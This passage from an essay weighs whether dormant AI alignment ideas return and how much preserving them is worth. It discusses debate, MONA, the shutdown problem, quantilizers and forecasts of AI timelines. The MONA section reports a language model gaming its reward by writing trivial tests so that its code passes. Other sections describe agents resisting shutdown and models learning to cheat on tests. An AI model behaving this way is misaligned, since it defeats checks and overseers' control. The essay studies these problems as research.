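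Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, found a way to keep the shorter format. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how probable each smaller claim is and does not have to find the error. The prover must then pick one of those probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can give every smaller claim a low probability, and the prover has no reliable way to show that any one of those probabilities is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average without much more computation than the prover uses.

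The drawback is that the protocol also rejects some correct arguments, because small changes in the probabilities of their steps would overturn the conclusion. An honest prover can win only if there is a way of breaking down the claim that is less sensitive to such changes. This is a theorem about idealised debaters, and it would take experiments with real models to find out how often such arguments are available.

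The 2025 protocol counts as a continuation under the six questions. Its introduction cites the 2018 proposal and the 2020 problem, and it keeps the proposal's mathematical framework and aims to solve the problem. Irving, an author of both the first paper and the latest, moved from OpenAI to the UK's AI Security Institute and then to an organisation called Resolution. New people also mattered. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of a stable argument, and the paper's July 2026 version credits the last three of its six authors with finding and correcting it.

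The history of debate may include a rediscovery. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that complexity theorists studied arguments between competing, all-powerful players in 1981, under different terminology, and proved stronger results in 1997. But according to the 2018 paper, debate came out of an attempt to understand amplification, Christiano's earlier proposal in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it up and giving the parts to an AI system. The paper's proof about PSPACE takes two sentences and relies on a theorem in a standard textbook. So the old mathematics reached alignment research through teaching, much as Amara's scheme reached Tomas in the invented example, except that the 2018 paper names the textbook.

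### Approval-directed agents and MONA

In 2014 Christiano suggested building agents that do whatever their overseer would most approve of, rather than agents that pursue a goal by any means they can find. Such an agent would have no reason to carry out a clever plan that its overseer could not understand. The suggestion was conceptual and had no experimental support.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, at Google DeepMind, tested something very close to it. Their concern was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over a whole task, so a system can learn to do something in an early step that makes cheating possible later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains the system to maximise, at each step, only

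r(MONA) = r(immediate) + r(approval)

where the second term is the overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be later on. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. It gains nothing from a plan whose benefits the overseer cannot foresee.

In one experiment, a language model had to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very simple tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but did poorly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. The approval has to come from prediction, however, because reward hacking returned when the researchers based approval on how a frozen copy of the model went on to complete the task.

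MONA appeared eleven years after Christiano's proposal, and he is not one of its authors. Farquhar and colleagues cite him and write that his approval-directed agents set out "a similar conceptual target", which they formalise and make testable. It is unclear from this wording whether they started from his idea or noticed the similarity afterwards.

Other evidence makes an independent rediscovery unlikely. Rohin Shah, MONA's senior author, is one of three people whom the 2018 debate paper thanks for comments on early versions, so he was reading Christiano's work on closely related proposals years before MONA. Work on the topic also continued in between. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2020 method called decoupled approval, which they consider similar to theirs, and a critique of short-sighted training from the same year. They also cite a 2021 method that is formally similar but was meant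 to speed up learning, and a 2012 study that trained agents short-sightedly on human feedback. The last two came from researchers with other aims, so at least the mathematics had more than one origin.

By 2025, developers had begun to train language models by reinforcement learning on longer tasks, where a model can spread a hack over several steps. Even so, Farquhar and colleagues revived the idea before it was needed. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, since it would reduce performance and the present risks are limited.

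### Shutdown, assistance games and quantilizers

The shutdown problem is how to design a capable agent that turns itself off when people press a button and doesn't try to make them press it or stop them from pressing it. In 2015 Nate Soares and three co-authors set out these requirements formally and showed that each solution they considered failed at least one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley took up the problem again in 2023. He proposes training agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer course of events. Such an agent would still try to do well in whatever time it has, but would not give up anything to postpone its shutdown.

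Thornley, who was not on the team that wrote the 2015 paper, builds openly on it, including its failures. This is probably the closest case here to a deliberate revival by an outsider. But the topic had not been completely dormant, because researchers at Berkeley had published their own analysis of off-switches in the meantime.

The same Berkeley group introduced assistance games. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues described a game in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows, so the robot has to work out what the person wants while helping. Such games are very hard to solve because the robot must keep track of a huge number of possible goals. AssistanceZero, published in 2025, combined predictions of what the person wants and will do next with the kind of search that DeepMind's AlphaZero uses to play chess. It was tested in a building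 game based on Minecraft. Russell and Anca Dragan worked on both the 2016 and 2025 papers, and in between Russell made the idea the centre of a popular book. The idea had lacked an algorithm that could cope with large games, and people who already believed in it supplied one.

Quantilizers are harder to classify. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action may choose one that exploits a mistake in the scoring. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers, which instead draw at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the actions that some trusted source, such as a person, might take. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the trusted source to take any given action, so if the source causes an average of c in hidden harm, the quantilizer causes at most c/q on average.

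Developers of language models often use best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n answers and a second model picks the one it rates highest. An answer can be picked only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single sample. Best-of-n therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. At n = 16, for example, no answer becomes more than 16 times as likely as it is in a single sample.

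Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers are mathematically similar, but this is weak evidence that one idea led to the other. Generating several answers and keeping the best is obvious enough that many people would think of it without any theory. Farquhar and colleagues do cite Taylor as someone who tried to prevent systems from over-optimising a reward, so some researchers on reward hacking still know Taylor's work. However, their paper is not about best-of-n sampling, and the citation doesn't show whether the people who developed that technique had heard of quantilizers. If they had not, they missed an existing argument about how much harm the technique can do.

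### A multiple without a dormant period

In October 2025 two teams published papers on "inoculation prompting". Training data sometimes contain behaviour that developers do not want a model to pick up, such as cheating on tests. The method adds to the training examples an instruction that explicitly asks for this behaviour. The model then tends to learn to behave this way when asked, and does so less once the instruction is removed.

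This is a simultaneous multiple of the kind that Hagstrom and the researchers studying protein structures counted. Many researchers were already worrying about the same fault in the same kind of model and had the tools to test a remedy within weeks, so nothing had been dormant. The shared name suggests that the teams were in contact before they published, so we can't tell from the papers how independently the idea arose. Either way, a dormant agenda doesn't have this many researchers working on the same problem, so this case is very little evidence of how quickly one would return.

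| Idea | First stated | Quiet period | What led to the later work | Earlier work cited? | Original authors involved? | What the later work reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of language models | By 2016 | None | Researchers from vision and AI safety turned to language models | Unevenly | Mostly not | Probing, neuron analysis, sparse coding |
| Debate | 2018 | None, but one problem stayed open for about five years | A new protocol | Yes | Yes (Irving) | The mathematical framework and a known failure |
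| Approval-directed agents | 2014 | Up to 11 years, with related work in between | Reinforcement learning on longer tasks | Yes | No | The concept |
| Shutdown problem | 2015 | Up to 8 years, with related work in between | A proposal from a philosopher | Yes | No | The requirements and failed solutions |
| Assistance games | 2016 | None | A better algorithm | Yes | Yes (Russell, Dragan) | The formal game |
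| Quantilizers | 2015 | Unclear | Possibly no return | By MONA; unclear for best-of-n | Not in MONA | Unclear |
| Inoculation prompting | 2025 | None | Two teams at about the same time | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

### What such a sample leaves out

The table contains no clear case of someone independently rediscovering a dormant alignment agenda. In the closest cases, the later authors knew the earlier work or at least cited it. A supporter of preservation could take this as good news, since old alignment ideas seem to come back through the people and papers that kept them in circulation.

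But the easiest way to find such cases is to follow a new paper's citations back to the old one, which makes that result likely from the start. If a team reinvented a forgotten proposal and never learned of it, there would be no citation to follow, and only a reader who remembered the old proposal could make the connection. Interpretability had plenty of such readers, with university posts and social media accounts, and they objected loudly. A dormant agenda has almost none. This probably helps explain why the one conspicuous reinvention in the table involved a field that was still active.

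The table leaves out ideas that never came back, so it can't show what share of agendas return. It would look the same whether five agendas had returned out of ten or out of a hundred. Merton's collection has the same gap, though it contains far more cases. The ideas in the table were also unusually prominent, because Christiano, Amodei and Russell are among the best-known people in the field and other researchers would have read almost anything they proposed. A little-funded agenda like QACI has had no such advantage, so the table probably makes a return look more likely than it is for most agendas.

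Silent borrowing, like Tomas's from the class exercise, is also missing or is mistaken for independent rediscovery. Alignment researchers have many opportunities to borrow this way, because much of the interpretability work circulated in chat servers and private workshops, which often leave nothing to cite. The debate paper's acknowledgments include thanks for discussions at a strategy retreat in January 2018, four months before the paper appeared, and anyone at the retreat could have taken the idea before there was a text to credit.

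We don't know how far these distortions cancel out. A fairer test would start with a list of old ideas and follow each one forward, whether or not anything came of it. The 2018 debate paper ends with five requests for future research, which allow a very small test of this kind. Researchers have since pursued at least two of them. Some tested debate in natural language, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed theory for debaters with limited computing power. But that paper is famous, and a useful test would need to cover everything people proposed in a given year, including the posts that hardly anyone read. Whoever carried it out would also have to recognise old ideas under new names, which many interpretability researchers failed to do.

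## How much time preservation saves before a deadline

The *deadline* for a lost alignment idea is the date after which reviving it would be too late to matter, for example because developers have already handed control to an AI system that the idea could have made safe. Slow rediscovery may be good enough if the deadline is far off, but if it is close, a few months could determine whether anyone gets to use the idea.

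### The wait and the work

The model below is illustrative, and its inputs are assumptions. Suppose a dormant idea has just become useful. Its *revival lag* is the time until someone takes it up plus the time then needed to get usable results from it. Without preservation, someone takes up the idea at a rate of *a* per year, and the work takes *d* years. With preservation, the rate is *b* and the work takes *e* years. The deadline is *T* years away.

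Work that starts with less than d years left will finish too late, so someone has to find the idea within T − d years. The chance that nobody does is exp(−a(T − d)). This is the earlier formula for the odds of an idea staying lost, adapted to a wait that can end at any moment. As long as T is at least as large as d and e, preservation raises the chance of having the idea in time by

G = exp(−a(T − d)) − exp(−b(T − e))

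If fewer than d years remain, an unpreserved idea has no chance and the first term is simply 1. The net value of preservation is

V × G + L − C

where V is the value of having the idea in time, L is the labour saved and C is the cost of preservation.

Before counting the work involved, we can estimate the wait for rediscovery. Clancy puts the yearly chance of rediscovery at 2–3% for ordinary ideas and tries 10% for important ones. At 2.5% a year, the chance that someone rediscovers an idea is 5% within two years, 12% within five years and 40% within 20 years. At 10% a year, the figures are 19%, 41% and 88%. So if nobody preserves an important idea, someone will probably rediscover it within 20 years, but probably not within two.

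Suppose preservation doubles the rate and the deadline is five years away. At a = 0.025, the chance of having the idea in time rises from 12% to 22%, a gain of about 10 percentage points. The gain peaks at 25 points near a = 0.14, where the chance rises from 50% to 75%. At a = 0.5, the gain is only about 8 points, because someone would have found the idea in time in 92% of cases without preservation.

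We can explain the peak by treating the doubled rate as a second search for the idea, independent of the ordinary one and equally likely to succeed. If x is the chance that a search fails, the second search makes a difference only when the ordinary one fails and the second succeeds, which has a probability of x(1 − x). This is largest when x is one half. The second search adds little at either extreme, because both searches usually fail when nobody wants the idea, and the ordinary search would find it anyway when everybody is working towards it.

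The peak occurs at a lower rate when the deadline is further away. With 20 years left, it is at about 0.035, not far above Clancy's range for ordinary ideas. With two years left, it is at about 0.35, which only a very popular topic is likely to reach. A more distant deadline therefore strengthens the case for preserving obscure agendas.

However, these results assume that preservation multiplies the existing rate. That is plausible for a store of old papers, which can only help people who are already looking for something like them. A funder could also pay someone to understand the agenda and watch for when it becomes useful, which would add to the rate even if nobody else were interested. If this person adds 0.05 a year and the deadline is five years away, the gain is 22 points for an idea that nobody else would ever find, 20 points at a = 0.025, 11 at a = 0.14 and 2 at a = 0.5. The gain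 no longer peaks at an intermediate rate, and the most neglected ideas gain the most. So the rule that unwanted ideas gain little applies only to preservation that relies on an interested reader turning up.

### When the work takes too long

Real ideas also need work after someone finds them. In the next example, the discovery rate a is 0.1, and a team without the earlier work needs two years to develop the idea (d = 2). Preservation can double the discovery rate to 0.2, halve the development time to one year, or do both.

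| Years to deadline | Chance of having the idea in time without preservation | Gain from doubling the rate | Gain from halving the work | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0 points | 10 points | 18 points |
| 3 | 10% | 9 points | 9 points | 23 points |
| 5 | 26% | 19 points | 7 points | 29 points |
| 10 | 55% | 25 points | 4 points | 28 points |
| 20 | 83% | 14 points | 2 points | 14 points |

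If the deadline is two years away and the work takes two years, a team has to start immediately. Even making the idea much easier to find doesn't help, because any wait makes the work late. Only shortening the work leaves time for someone to find the idea and still finish. If the deadline is 20 years away, saving a year of work hardly matters.

In this example, the two kinds of help are equally useful when the deadline is three years away. Material that lets a team start quickly, such as code that still runs, is more useful if the deadline is sooner, while making sure that people come across the idea is more useful if it is later. Which one to fund therefore depends on the deadline, and forecasters disagree about that by decades.

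### Forecasts as deadlines

The shortest recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development. The term refers roughly to the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

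The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher is a reasonable choice of deadline because such a system could build its own successors. Lifland and his co-authors think that companies are not on track to align it, and that letting a misaligned one improve AI further would leave humanity in a very bad position. If a safety method were ready a year after that deadline, there might be no one left to adopt it.

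Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They report that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

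Outsiders can't check much of this. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues' methods for turning the estimate into a date give a narrow range, from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, but several of them rely on the same few measurements.

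In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a much longer deadline, based on a survey from April and May 2026. Respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters,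 people with a strong record of prediction, gave a median of 2047.

These dates may be too late for our purposes. A system could make an alignment idea useless well before the system was on sale and cheap enough to meet the definition. The experts may also have underestimated the pace of progress. They expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

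The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio on the results, gives 2042 as the year by which respondents thought this had an even chance. When the survey asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Only 10% of those invited replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

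If we take these dates as deadlines and still assume that preservation doubles the rate and cuts the work from two years to one, the model gives the following gains.

| Deadline | Years from late 2026 | Gain at a = 0.1 | Gain at a = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| End of 2028 (Zvi) | 2 | 18 points | 5 points |
| 2042 (AI Impacts survey, all tasks) | 16 | 20 points | 23 points |
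| 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, experts) | 24 | 10 points | 26 points |
| 2098 (AI Impacts survey, all occupations) | 72 | 0 points | 15 points |

A year of work is already too much for a deadline at the end of 2027. Preservation can still help if it greatly shortens the remaining work. With three months of work left and a rate of 0.2, the chance of having the idea in time would be 14%. But somebody would need to have done most of the work already, so it is probably too late to begin preserving an agenda for that deadline.

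Averaging the forecasts and planning for the middle date would be a mistake. If we think deadlines of one year and 24 years are equally likely, the expected gain at a = 0.1 is the average of 0 and 10 points, which is 5. The gain for the average deadline, 12.5 years, is 25 points. Using the average deadline would overstate the benefit fivefold, because preservation helps most when the deadline falls in a period that is unlikely under either forecast.

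It is better to use a whole distribution of deadlines. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance that AI could replace a leading company's human software engineers by January 2030, and 80% by January 2035. This milestone comes earlier than a superhuman AI researcher, so the forecast is only an example of a distribution here. If we use a two-year deadline for the period before 2030, a five-year deadline for the next five years, and a 20-year deadline for everything later, then doubling the rate and halving the work together gain about 20 points, while either alone gains about 7. Halstead has since moved towards earlier dates, which favours reducing the work over raising the rate.

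His forecast will probably change again. Kokotajlo's median date for the same software milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030 before the METR report and 2027 after it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of experts it reviewed had shortened its forecasts in recent years, and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

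Zvi thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when events take longer. This suggests that a funder of preservation should pay for some work that helps quickly and some that stays useful for longer. A deliberate slowdown would also change the calculation, since the AI Futures forecasts assume there won't be one. If a pause moved the deadline from one year to five, the gain in the first example would rise from zero to 29 points. People who expect a pause of a few years should therefore care more about preservation. If the pause lasted decades, preservation would matter less, because many ideas would be rediscovered without it.

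### What reinvention costs

The model so far covers only the chance of having an idea in time. Preservation can also save work on an idea that would have been rediscovered anyway. If a team of three needs two years to reinvent an idea it could have revived in one, reinvention wastes three person-years.

That saving occurs only if someone would have returned to the idea without preservation. With a five-year deadline and a = 0.1, the chance of a return in time is 26%, so the expected saving is only about 0.8 person-years. Preservation also doesn't reduce the expected total work on the idea. Without preservation, the expected labour is 26% of six person-years, or about 1.6. With it, the team needs only three person-years, but the chance of a return in time is 55%, so the expected labour is about 1.7. Preservation therefore roughly doubles the chance that researchers have the idea before the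 deadline, for about the same expected effort.

Suppose that preserving an agenda means paying one person half-time for the five years, or 2.5 person-years of work. Subtracting the labour saved leaves about 1.7 person-years, in return for a 29-point increase in the chance of having the idea in time. Preservation is justified if having the idea in time is worth more than about six person-years of research.

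But funders don't know in advance which agenda will matter. If they have to preserve 20 agendas to include one that matters, preservation takes 50 person-years, and the idea has to be worth about 170 person-years. Arb Research counted more than 500 people doing routine adjustment of model outputs, who together do that much work in about four months. An idea that made a real difference to the safety of advanced AI could easily be worth more. But if only one preserved agenda in 500 ever mattered, paying half a salary for each would be hard to defend, and a cheaper form of preservation would make more sense.

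Researchers who reinvent earlier work can also lose credit. Hill and Stein found that scooped teams lose citations, and that the loss grows with the gap between the two publications. Clancy suspects that scientists are less forgiving when a project began after the earlier work was public. This gives academics a good reason to search the literature first. An engineer who needs a safety method for next month's model may not care about credit, and has less reason to search for old work unless searching is quicker than starting again.

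Labour is also worth more when time is short. A team of three with two years left can do six person-years of work. If it uses all six to reinvent one idea, it cannot work on anything else before the deadline.

### Two readings of a rediscovery

If Tomas arrives at Amara's scheme independently, preservation may have been unnecessary or it may have failed. It was unnecessary if the idea was quick to recreate, so that d is hardly longer than e. It failed if e could have been much shorter than d but Tomas never found the paper.

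We could distinguish between these explanations by comparing how long Tomas took with how long a colleague who started from the paper took. If he built a working version in three weeks and the colleague needed two, it hardly matters that he missed the paper. If he took 18 months and the colleague needed three months, most of his effort was avoidable.

An experiment could measure this directly. Researchers who know neither version of an idea could all receive the same problem, and a randomly chosen half could also receive the old papers. The difference in how long the two groups take to get a working result would be an estimate of d − e. The main difficulty is that both groups would be told there is a problem worth solving, and seeing that may have been part of Amara's achievement. There may also be few people who are new to the subject but capable of doing the research.

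Tomas's own records would take less effort to check. If he searched for sensible terms and didn't find Amara's paper, that would be good evidence of a retrieval failure. If he didn't search because he correctly expected to build the scheme in an afternoon, the idea was easy to recreate. An idea can be both impossible to find and easy to recreate, in which case losing the paper doesn't matter very much.

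Overlapping patent applications fell only modestly when the US patent office began publishing applications earlier. Many inventors may have continued to miss the earlier applications, since, as Clancy points out, searching patent records is an art and people can miss an invention that is on public record. That would be a retrieval failure, which an archive alone cannot fix. Other inventors may have known about an overlapping application and filed anyway. These explanations are hard to separate. The drop in overlapping applications measures the effect of publication, so we can't use it to estimate how much labour good retrieval would have saved.

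Any sample of rediscoveries also exaggerates how easy ideas are to recreate, because ideas that take three weeks to recreate come back often, while those that take six years may come back only after everyone who tried earlier has given up, or never. Even if every recorded rediscovery in alignment was easy, the agendas still dormant could be the difficult ones. Finding out would require trying to recreate a few.

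### One advance that prompts both

In the version of the model where preservation doubles the rate, preservation acts as a second search, independent of the first. This is often unrealistic, because a single advance, such as better language models, can prompt people who remember an old proposal to revive it and others who have never heard of it to think of it themselves.

Suppose such an advance has an even chance of arriving before the deadline. If it does, each search has a 90% chance of success, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each search then succeeds half the time overall, just as at the peak of the original model. But the second search now adds only 9 percentage points to the chance of success, instead of 25, because the two usually succeed or fail together. A funder who assumed they were independent would expect almost three times the real benefit.

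Shortening the work may become more valuable under the same conditions. In the extreme case, everyone notices the idea as soon as the advance arrives, with or without preservation, so a higher rate of noticing is worthless because there is no wait to shorten. Suppose a team needs two years without the earlier work (d) and one year with it (e). Preservation then determines whether the team finishes in time only if the advance comes between one and two years before the deadline. With an earlier advance the team finishes either way, and with a later one it fails either way. If the advance is equally likely to come at any time in the T years before the deadline, the chance that preservation makes the difference is (d − e)/T, provided T is at least d. That chance is 5% for a 20-year deadline, 20% for a five-year one and 50% for a two-year one.

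Simultaneous discoveries are some evidence for a common trigger. Clancy describes how Bikard looked for pairs of biomedical papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same parentheses, and found 10,927. The papers in a pair tend to have similar wording and close dates, and often appeared back to back in one journal issue. If each idea had a small constant chance of rediscovery every year, second discoveries would usually come many years after the first, so something probably made these discoveries possible, or attractive, at about the same time. But the method favours close dates, because authors are less likely to cite a discovery and a much later repetition as equals. Journals also sometimes hold one paper to publish it beside another.

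The two teams behind inoculation prompting fit the same pattern, although they may have been in contact. A study could test for a common trigger by following old alignment ideas forward and recording which ones people had preserved and when each became practical. If preserved and unpreserved ideas both returned in bursts after major advances in AI, a common trigger would be likely, and most of the value of preservation would come from the work it saved. If preserved ideas returned several years before unpreserved ones, people were probably missing opportunities that preservation helped others see.

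The comparison would be biased if people had mainly preserved ideas that already looked important. Researchers would have been likely to rediscover those ideas anyway, so their quick return would make preservation look more effective than it was. A funder with more candidate agendas than money could avoid this bias by choosing by lottery which ones to preserve and tracking what happens to the rest.

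## What the earlier work adds when an idea returns

The estimates above treat a revived idea and a reinvented one as equally good. But a team that starts from the old papers may avoid mistakes that set its predecessors back years, or it may copy those mistakes. The value of preserving the earlier work therefore depends on whether it makes the returning idea better, as well as on how soon the idea returns.

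### Papers that nobody cited for decades

A *sleeping beauty* is a paper that researchers hardly cite for many years and then suddenly cite a lot. Early searches for such papers used arbitrary cut-offs for the length of neglect and the number of later citations. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) replaced the cut-offs with a single score, the *beauty coefficient*.

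To calculate it, we count a paper's citations in each year up to the year in which it received the most. We then draw a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in the peak year. For each year, we take the gap between the line and the actual citations and divide it by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. The beauty coefficient B is the sum of the results:

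B = Σ [L(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t))

Here c(t) is the number of citations t years after publication, and L(t) is the height of the line. The table shows the calculation for an invented paper that peaks at 20 citations after five years.

| Years since publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
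| Gap | 0 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 0 |
| Gap divided by citations (or by 1) | 0 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 0 |

The last row adds up to a B of 30. B would be 0 if the citations had risen steadily to the same peak, because they would have followed the line, and 90 if the paper had received no citations until it got 20 in its tenth year. Ke and colleagues date a paper's awakening to the year when its citations are furthest below the line, which is year 4 here.

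They calculated B for 22.4 million papers in the natural and social sciences. The scores formed a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. For the 15 papers with the highest scores, the awakening came between 46 and 101 years after publication. The longest wait, from 1901 to 2002, was for a paper by the statistician Karl Pearson on principal component analysis, a method of summarising many variables with a few.

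The ideas were lost for less time than these waits suggest. Statisticians were using principal component analysis routinely long before 2002, but rarely cited Pearson for it. The list also includes Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 argument that quantum mechanics is incomplete, which physicists had certainly not forgotten when the paper "awakened" in 1994. B measures attention to a text, and people may have learned the idea elsewhere.

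In physics, new experiments often ended a paper's neglect. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) gives the example of Philip Wallace, who calculated in 1947 how electrons would behave in a single layer of graphite. His paper attracted little attention for 56 years, until Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov learned how to make such layers, now called graphene. Aghayeva's *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* gives two other reasons for neglect: scientists may lack a theory that makes sense of a discovery, or the author may have published it somewhere obscure.

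An emergency, like a new experiment, can revive interest in old work. Miura, Asatani and Sakata (2021), in *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince*, found more sleeping beauties (papers recognized long after publication) in coronavirus research than in any other specialty. One paper, on what the SARS virus did to the brains of mice, had 26 citations by the end of 2019, and the total rose to 306 after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

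The new readers often come from other fields. Of the 1,000 papers with the highest B, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. But when Miura and colleagues looked for the paper that set off each revival, which they call the "prince", they found that it was usually in the same field as the sleeping beauty. For each of 36,847 sleeping beauties, they chose the paper published within five years of its awakening that was most often cited alongside it. Of these princes, 29.4% were in a different field from the sleeping beauty, compared with 38.2% for a random sample of citations.

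Both results could be right if someone in a nearby specialty usually notices the old paper first and more distant fields follow. But the two teams also defined fields differently, one by journal and the other by which papers cite each other. Neither result helps a funder much in choosing whom to tell about a dormant agenda.

Many of these papers were rediscovered without anyone looking after them. Pearson had been dead for more than 60 years by 2002, so a stored text can be enough for an idea to return. Several of the texts are self-contained, which helps. The paper with the second-highest score gives a recipe for making graphite oxide, and others give a formula for estimating particle size from X-rays and a way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion. A reader can use any of these without knowing what the author planned to do next. An alignment agenda may consist largely of unfinished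 arguments and hunches about what to try, which are harder to learn from a text.

Researchers sometimes revive their own sleeping beauties. Ke and colleagues trace the revival of Eugene Garfield's 1955 paper on citation indexes to later articles by Garfield himself.

Most neglected papers stay neglected. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) examined 989,205 physics papers that had no citations in their first five years. Only 52 of them, about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. He also used looser criteria, examining 1,035,533 physics papers that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years. Of these, 389, or about one in 2,700, averaged at least five a year over the next ten. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance of a similar revival for little-cited medical papers at about one in a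 thousand.

Many of the remaining papers probably deserved little attention, so these figures don't measure how much good work is lost. Ke and colleagues' results don't either, because they excluded papers that had never been cited, over a third of their database.

We don't have a reliable figure for the typical wait. Miura and colleagues report an average of 27.9 years between a sleeping beauty and its prince, but the average fell to 16 years when they used data covering a shorter period. Even a 16-year wait would miss most of the deadlines in the forecasts.

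### What Mendel's paper added in 1900

Gregor Mendel presented his experiments on peas in 1865 and published them the next year. When he crossed plants that differed in a trait such as seed colour, all the offspring resembled one parent. In the next generation, about a quarter of the plants showed the other parent's trait. In modern terms, each plant carries two copies of a gene and passes on one at random, and the hidden trait appears only when both copies are the version that produces it.

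*1900*, a page from the US genome research institute (NHGRI), gives the familiar account that Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich Tschermak each worked out the laws of inheritance independently and found Mendel's paper only when they checked the literature before publishing. If so, the paper survived for 34 years and then contributed little except Mendel's claim to priority.

Historians have studied the three men's claims to independent rediscovery for decades and reached varying conclusions (Zevenhuizen, 2021, *Recognizing Mendel*). According to the encyclopedia entry *Vries, Hugo de*, de Vries had certainly deduced the laws from his own experiments by 1896. Moore, in *The "Rediscovery" of Mendel's Work*, objects that de Vries reported a ratio of two to one for hairy and hairless plants in 1897 and changed it to three to one in 1900. The counts were 99 and 54. If the true ratio were three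 to one, chance would produce a result this far off only about once in 300 experiments. De Vries also replaced his own terms, "active" and "latent", with Mendel's "dominant" and "recessive".

According to Gliboff's *The Mendelian and Non-Mendelian Origins of Genetics* (2015), Correns seems to have read Mendel's paper as early as 1896 without making much of it. By 1900 he had results of his own and ranked it among the best papers ever written on hybrids. He had the same text both times, so an archive could not have helped him more in 1896. He needed to be working on the problem before he could see the paper's value.

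Gliboff argues that Mendel's paper gave its readers "a theory to work on". Breeders had often seen parental traits disappear in hybrids and return in the next generation, but they had also seen many crosses that followed no such pattern. All three rediscoverers had noticed three-to-one ratios in their own plants. They took from Mendel the suggestion to treat these simple cases as basic and extend the theory to the exceptions one at a time.

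Mendel had listed several exceptions himself. When he crossed beans with white and purple-red flowers, later generations had flowers in a range of colours, and only occasionally white. He suggested that more than one factor might determine the colour. If either of two independent factors is enough to produce some colour, only one plant in 16 (¼ × ¼) lacks both and has white flowers. Someone reading his paper in 1900 therefore found the rule, a case that didn't fit it and a possible explanation for that case.

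Mendel's data were useful too. Correns worked out that crosses between plants differing in two traits should produce four types of offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel never stated this ratio, but Correns supported it with Mendel's counts as well as his own results from maize. Replacing Mendel's data would have been slow, because his experiments had taken about a decade and involved almost 28,000 plants.

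Moore thinks Mendel's paper was typical science for its day and became famous mainly because de Vries beat Correns to publication and Correns preferred that Mendel get the credit. This may well explain Mendel's fame, but it doesn't explain why the rediscoverers spent years working through the exceptions, since a citation would have been enough to settle who came first.

### Failures and reasons for stopping

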